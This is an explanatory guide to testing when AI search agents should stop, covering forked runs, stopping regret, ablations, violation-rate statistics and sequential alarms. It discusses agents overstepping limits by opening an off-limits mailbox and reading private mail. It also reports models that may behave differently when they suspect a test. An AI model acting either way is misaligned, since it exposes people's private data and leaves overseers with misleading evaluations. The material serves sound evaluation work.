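A tester can't tell from success rates whether an agent stopped at the right point, so the tester has to find out what would have happened if the agent had stopped earlier or searched longer.

### Forking a recorded run

The tester needs tasks with known answers and a copy of the agent's working environment. The agent does each task as usual while the harness saves the conversation, files and accounts after every result. The tester then returns to each saved point and takes four steps:

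1. Ask the agent, in a copy of the conversation that it never sees again, how likely it is to succeed if it keeps searching and how likely if it answers now.
2. In a second copy, withdraw the tools and make the agent answer.
3. In a third copy, let the agent continue until it stops by itself. The recorded run already provides one such continuation.
4. Subtract the success rate of the forced answers from that of the continuations. This is the realized gain, which the tester compares with the gain the agent predicted.

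A single branch can only succeed or fail, so the tester groups points where the agent made similar predictions. The figures in this table are invented.

| Predicted gain (points) | Right if it answers now (%) | Right if it continues (%) | Realized gain (points) | How often the agent continued (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 82 | 2 | 70 |
| 10 | 60 | 71 | 11 | 75 |
| 30 | 40 | 68 | 28 | 90 |
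| 50 | 20 | 45 | 25 | 95 |

Suppose making the extra searches is as bad as losing 5 points of success. The agent's worst prediction is in the last row, but it does no harm because continuing is still worthwhile. In the first row, the prediction is nearly right but the agent still continues 70% of the time, at an average net loss of 3 points, so better predictions wouldn't fix the problem.

When Zhang, Wan and colleagues used forks like these in their study of failing sources, their question about the chances of success mentioned "an unspecified number of tool interactions", so the agents had to guess how many searches they had left. At 89–98% of points, the agents obeyed the instruction to answer, but many of the answers were only a placeholder copied from the instructions, such as the word "answer". When the researchers asked again for a real answer, Qwen3-8B's success on a source that never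 worked rose from 14% to 19%, so a forced answer can understate what an agent knows.

Estimates from the forks closely matched what happened when agents stopped. The researchers used the forks to estimate how often three models would succeed if they answered after five useless results in a row. The estimates were 37.8%, 27.1% and 21.6%. When the harness enforced that rule in new runs, the models succeeded 37.2%, 27.1% and 22.4% of the time.

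Once the forks exist, a tester can score many stopping rules without running the agent again. *Adaptive Stopping of Streamed Reasoning for Language Model Agents* (2026) uses this to train a stopping rule, since waiting only reveals the next part of a recording. If a rule stops with probability 0.5 at each of the first two points and always stops at the third, its score is the average of the results at those points, weighted 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. The tester can reuse the forks only for rules that change nothing except when the agent stops. Telling the agent its budget may also change what it searches for, so testing it requires new runs.

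### Regret for stopping at the wrong point

Stopping regret is the payoff at the best stopping point minus the payoff where the agent stopped. Suppose the office assistant finds the unsigned draft on its first search and the signed contract on its third, and each search lowers the payoff by 0.03.

| Searches made | Value of the answer | Payoff after costs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
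| 3 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.85 |

Stopping after one search has a regret of 0.09, and stopping after five has a regret of 0.06. Feng and colleagues proved that this kind of regret is the sum of the agent's losses from each wrong decision. An assistant that makes five searches loses 0.03 by continuing after the third and another 0.03 by continuing after the fourth. The tester can therefore see which decisions lost the most, which a plain count of errors would not show.

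Even a perfect agent has some regret, because the best stopping point is clear only in hindsight. Lower average regret still indicates the better policy. In the earlier example, the assistant was right to report the draft's date and leave the archive closed. But in the 30% of cases where the archive holds the signed contract, opening it would have gained 0.09, so the assistant's average regret is 0.027. Always opening the archive would give an average regret of 0.042.

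A fairer standard is the best simple rule that uses only what the agent could have known. Zhang, Wan and colleagues compared three unaided models with rules that stopped after a set number of results, after a set number of useless results in a row, or at whichever came first. When searching carried no penalty, the models' success rates were 6 to 13 points below the best rule's. With a penalty of 0.05 per call, the models fell short by 0.14 to 0.28. The penalty also changed which rule was best. For Qwen3-8B, the best rule was to answer after seven results without the penalty, but after five results or three useless ones in a row with it.

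The researchers chose the best rule on the same runs they used to measure it, which probably makes the agents look slightly worse than they are. A tester can avoid this by choosing the rule on half the tasks and measuring regret on the other half. All forks from one task should stay in the same half, because they share a question and much of their evidence.

### Changing one condition at a time

Regret measures how much an agent loses but not what makes it stop. The tester can find the cause by repeating the same tasks with one change at a time. The table shows what four kinds of office assistant would do.

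| What makes the assistant stop | Budget doubled | Source never works | No signed contract exists | Mailbox open but off limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated judgment | Stops at the same point | Leaves after enough failures | Reports where it looked | Leaves it closed |
| A fixed number of searches | Stops at the same point | Stops at the usual number | Stops at the usual number | Opens it if it ranks early |
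| The deadline | Searches twice as long | Searches to the deadline | Searches to the deadline | May open it once other sources fail |
| The first plausible result | Stops at the same point | Searches on or guesses | Reports the draft's date as certain | Seldom gets that far |

Doubling the budget identifies only agents that keep searching until their budget runs out. This test is most informative when the original budget was already ample, because a calibrated agent should also search longer if a tight limit had been cutting off worthwhile searches.

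For the second change, the tester should mix sources that recover with sources that never do, as in the experiment with failing sources. The tester should also compare runs at the same step, as in the time-matched contrast.

The last change needs a matching version in which the manager and her colleague have agreed that the assistant may search his mailbox. An assistant that doesn't search the mailbox in either version may avoid all mailboxes, even when it has permission. Some prompts should also leave the ban unstated, as in the consent comparison by Qu, Zhang and colleagues.

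### Judging each tool call

Forking every run is expensive, so some researchers score the recorded calls instead. Iskandar and Gamez (2026), in *Eta Given Delta*, define the marginal tool utility of a call as

Δ = P(success | calls up to and including this one) − P(success | calls before it)

Reading an archive's index, as in the earlier example, can therefore have positive utility. Measuring Δ exactly would take many continuations from both points. Iskandar and Gamez instead had another model, GPT-5.4, judge only whether each call's utility was positive. Tool efficiency is the share of calls with positive utility.

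The researchers tested this on 25 software-repair tasks with two agents, GPT-5.3-Codex and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each agent could consult system logs, staff discussions and a project tracker. The judge rated most calls to the logs useful and most calls to the other two sources useless. They then removed sources to check these ratings.

| Sources available | GPT-5.3-Codex, tasks solved | Gemini 3.1 Pro, tasks solved | GPT-5.3-Codex, efficiency | Gemini 3.1 Pro, efficiency |
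|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 8 | 9 | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Logs only | 9 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| None | 6 | 5 | – | – |

Removing the discussions and the tracker more than halved the agents' calls to these sources without lowering the number of tasks solved. This result supports the judge's ratings of those two sources. The evidence that the logs helped is weaker because it comes from three or four tasks per agent.

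The sign of Δ is a poor guide to when an agent should stop. It is the same whether a call raises the chance of success by one percentage point or fifty, and it doesn't reflect the call's cost or side effects. For example, if the office assistant found the contract in the colleague's mailbox, the judge could rate that call the most useful of the run.

### Errors in exploring and in using what the agent knows

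Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, do without a judge. Their agents walk around a grid looking for tasks, some of which they can complete only after others. The tasks have meaningless labels, so a model can't rely on what it already knows about the world. At every step, a program works out which moves could be productive:

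| State of the search | Productive moves |
|---|---|
| The agent knows of no task it can complete | Explore new cells |
| The agent can complete the final goal | Go to the goal |
| Other tasks are ready and no reachable cell is new | Go to one of those tasks |
| Other tasks are ready and some cells are new | Either |

A move that brings the agent no closer to any productive place is an error. It counts as an exploration error in the first state, an exploitation error in the second and third, and both in the last. But if there are several productive places, an agent could pace back and forth forever while always approaching one of them. So the program also keeps a "stale score" for the moves since the agent last made progress. The score rises when the agent closes a loop through familiar cells, or uses the same cell or path more than twice, and each rise counts as an error.

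Across 13 models, those with fewer exploration errors succeeded much more often, while exploitation errors had almost no relationship with success. Giving the agent an organized record of what it had found reduced both kinds of error. With that record, GPT-4.1's exploration error rate fell from 0.30 to 0.05, and its success rate rose from 63.0% to 92.6%. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both succeeded every time, so their success rates did not show that Gemini explored more than Claude late in its runs.

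For a search agent, the second state is like already having the signed contract, when any further exploring is over-search. The metric can't measure under-search because these agents had no option to give up. It also counts every unexplored place as worth visiting, so in an office the tester would first have to remove forbidden sources, such as the mailbox, from the map.

### Repeating the same task

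A single run can't show whether an agent failed because of a bad habit or bad luck. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) describes pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts at a task. In an earlier test of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o succeeded in 61% of single attempts and in all eight attempts 25% of the time. If it had a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all eight only about 2% of the time (0.61^8), so it must have been reliable on some tasks and poor on others.

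The same comparison is useful for stopping. If an agent stops too soon on the same few tasks every time, it probably misreads something about them. If it stops too soon on different tasks each time, the cause is more likely random error, and a second check before it finishes might catch many of these early stops.

Khanal and colleagues ran ten open models on 396 tasks, three times each in two harnesses. On software tasks, the average score with partial credit fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, but on document tasks it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. Short software tasks alone would be a poor test of an agent's reliability on long ones.

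They also looked for "meltdowns", in which an agent loses its way. Their program flags a run when the mix of tools in the last five calls suddenly becomes more disordered. It flagged up to 19% of runs by the strongest models. It would miss an agent that keeps sending useless queries to the same search tool, because using a single tool gives a disorder score of zero.

### Scoring success, effort and side effects together

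An agent can look safe simply because it gets little done, as happened with the plan-first harness in Cao and colleagues' tests. In this invented comparison, correctly reporting that no contract exists counts as a right answer.

| Assistant | Right, within scope (%) | Right, overstepped (%) | Wrong, within scope (%) | Wrong, overstepped (%) | Average searches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely searches | 20 | 0 | 80 | 0 | 1 |
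| Searches everything | 65 | 25 | 5 | 5 | 14 |
| Stops well | 75 | 1 | 24 | 0 | 5 |

The first assistant has the best safety record, and the second is right most often, in 90% of runs. The third is the most useful, but the tester can see this only by scoring both safety and correctness in the same runs. The average number of searches should include failed runs because the longest searches often end in failure.

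Combining the columns into a single score would let a high enough success rate make up for reading private mail. It is better to set a limit on overstepping first, then compare the success and effort of the agents that stay within it.

### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agent has no violations in 300 independent runs. If its true violation rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)^300. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 0.01, so at 95% confidence the violation rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 100 violations in 10,000 runs.

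The upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of clean runs, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean runs. A single violation in 300 runs raises the upper limit to about 1.6%.

The runs must also be independent. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if whether the agent commits a violation depends almost entirely on the task, the test has effectively sampled only 30 cases. With no violations in 30 cases, the upper limit on the violation rate is about 10%. If the tester's program detects only half of all violations, that limit doubles to about 20%.

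*G-CARB* (2026) shows that counting steps instead of runs can hide most of the risk. If an agent takes 100 steps per run and reads private mail on the last step in 20% of runs, only 0.2% of its steps are violations, even though 20% of its runs contain one.

The tester should also fix the number of runs in advance. *CELEUS* (2026) points out that an ordinary confidence interval can become invalid if the tester keeps updating it and uses it to decide when to stop testing.

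### Statistical guarantees for stopping

Some methods turn test results into a guarantee. In conformal risk control, the developer runs an agent on a set of calibration tasks and picks a stopping threshold that keeps the average loss on new tasks at or below a target. With 99 calibration runs and a target of 5%, the threshold may allow at most four violations, because the method adds one imaginary violation and one imaginary run, which gives (4 + 1)/(99 + 1) = 5%. *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) contrasts this with Learn-then-Test, which keeps the risk at or below the target with a stated confidence instead of only on average.

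Conformal risk control assumes that the calibration tasks and new tasks are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information. The steps of one run aren't exchangeable, since each depends on earlier ones, so the guarantee should cover whole runs, as it does in *ToolChain-CRC* (2026). *Do I Need the Cloud?* (2026), which decides when a small model should hand a step to a larger one, adjusts the model's probabilities to be right on average. It notes that this is weaker than a conformal guarantee.

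The standard method also assumes that a more cautious threshold never increases the loss. This holds for unauthorized access if the threshold only ends runs earlier, because stopping earlier can't add a violation to a recorded run. It doesn't hold for wrong answers, because another search can correct a wrong answer or make a correct one wrong. A developer could therefore get a guarantee about unauthorized mailbox access more easily than one about wrong renewal dates.

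Sequential methods let a tester check the results after every run. They use an e-process, which can be thought of as the money held by a gambler who starts with 1 unit and bets that the agent is worse than the tester allows. If the agent is acceptable, the gambler can't expect to make a profit, and the chance that the money ever reaches 20 units is at most 1/20, or 5%.

Suppose the acceptable violation rate is 1%. After each run without a violation, the gambler's money is multiplied by 0.95, and after each violation by 5.95. At a rate of exactly 1%, the average multiplier is 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 5.95 = 1. Three violations in 40 runs would multiply the money by about 32, and the tester could raise the alarm. *ToolChain-CRC* proposes an alarm of this kind that can stop an agent or call in a person.

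The runs don't have to be independent for this, but the chance of a violation must stay at or below 1% whatever happened in earlier runs, and the program has to observe the violations. The 5% limits only false alarms and doesn't guarantee that the alarm will catch a bad agent quickly.

*Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) applies the idea to the stopping decision. It uses one e-process to collect evidence for answering and another for abstaining, so it needs no calibration tasks. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses a separate e-process for each confidence threshold at which a model might act. The first method addresses when a model should stop reasoning. For a search agent, the evidence would also have to reflect what an unopened source might contain, which neither method's guarantee covers.

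### What can invalidate the test

If violations are rare, even a good judge can give a misleading rate. Suppose 1% of 10,000 runs contain a violation, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the clean runs. It flags 90 real violations and 198 clean runs, for an apparent rate of 2.9%. People should therefore check the flagged runs and a sample of the unflagged runs.

Judges are more reliable on simple questions. In the study by Zhang, Wan and colleagues, two models labeled the same search results. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, their agreement was 0.93 on whether a result was useful and new, but 0.62 when they had to choose among five categories.

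A program can sometimes replace the judge. In *When May an Agent Stop?* (2026), an agent may finish only if every required part of its answer cites evidence from the run and a program can reproduce any calculated value. No agent stopped without support in 66 runs under this rule, compared with 40 of 66 under another controller. The true rate under the rule could still be about 4% by the earlier formula. The check also can't establish that the evidence is true, so the office assistant could pass it by citing the unsigned draft unless the rule required a signature.

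Missing records are harder to correct. A command-line tool can send several queries in what looks like one call, and a helper agent may log its searches separately. The tester should record access at the source, for example on the mail server. The tester should also plant a distinctive phrase in a mailbox the agent is not allowed to read and check whether it appears in an answer.

A model that suspects a test may behave worse than usual, as the newer models may have done in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident. It may also behave better, because a mailbox that conveniently contains the contract may look like a trap. A tester can build tasks from past requests with invented private data, then compare obviously artificial versions with realistic ones. If the results differ, the rate measured in tests is a poor guide to ordinary use. If they don't, the model may still have recognized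 both versions as tests, so the developer also needs to monitor real runs.

A test result applies only to the model, harness and tools that the developer tested. A new search engine can make a fifth query worthwhile where the old one would have returned nothing new, and a new connector can give the agent access to accounts that weren't in the test. After such a change, the old calibration tasks are no longer exchangeable with the agent's new work, so the conformal guarantee lapses too. The developer should repeat the forks and the mailbox test before release, and keep the sequential alarm running afterwards.
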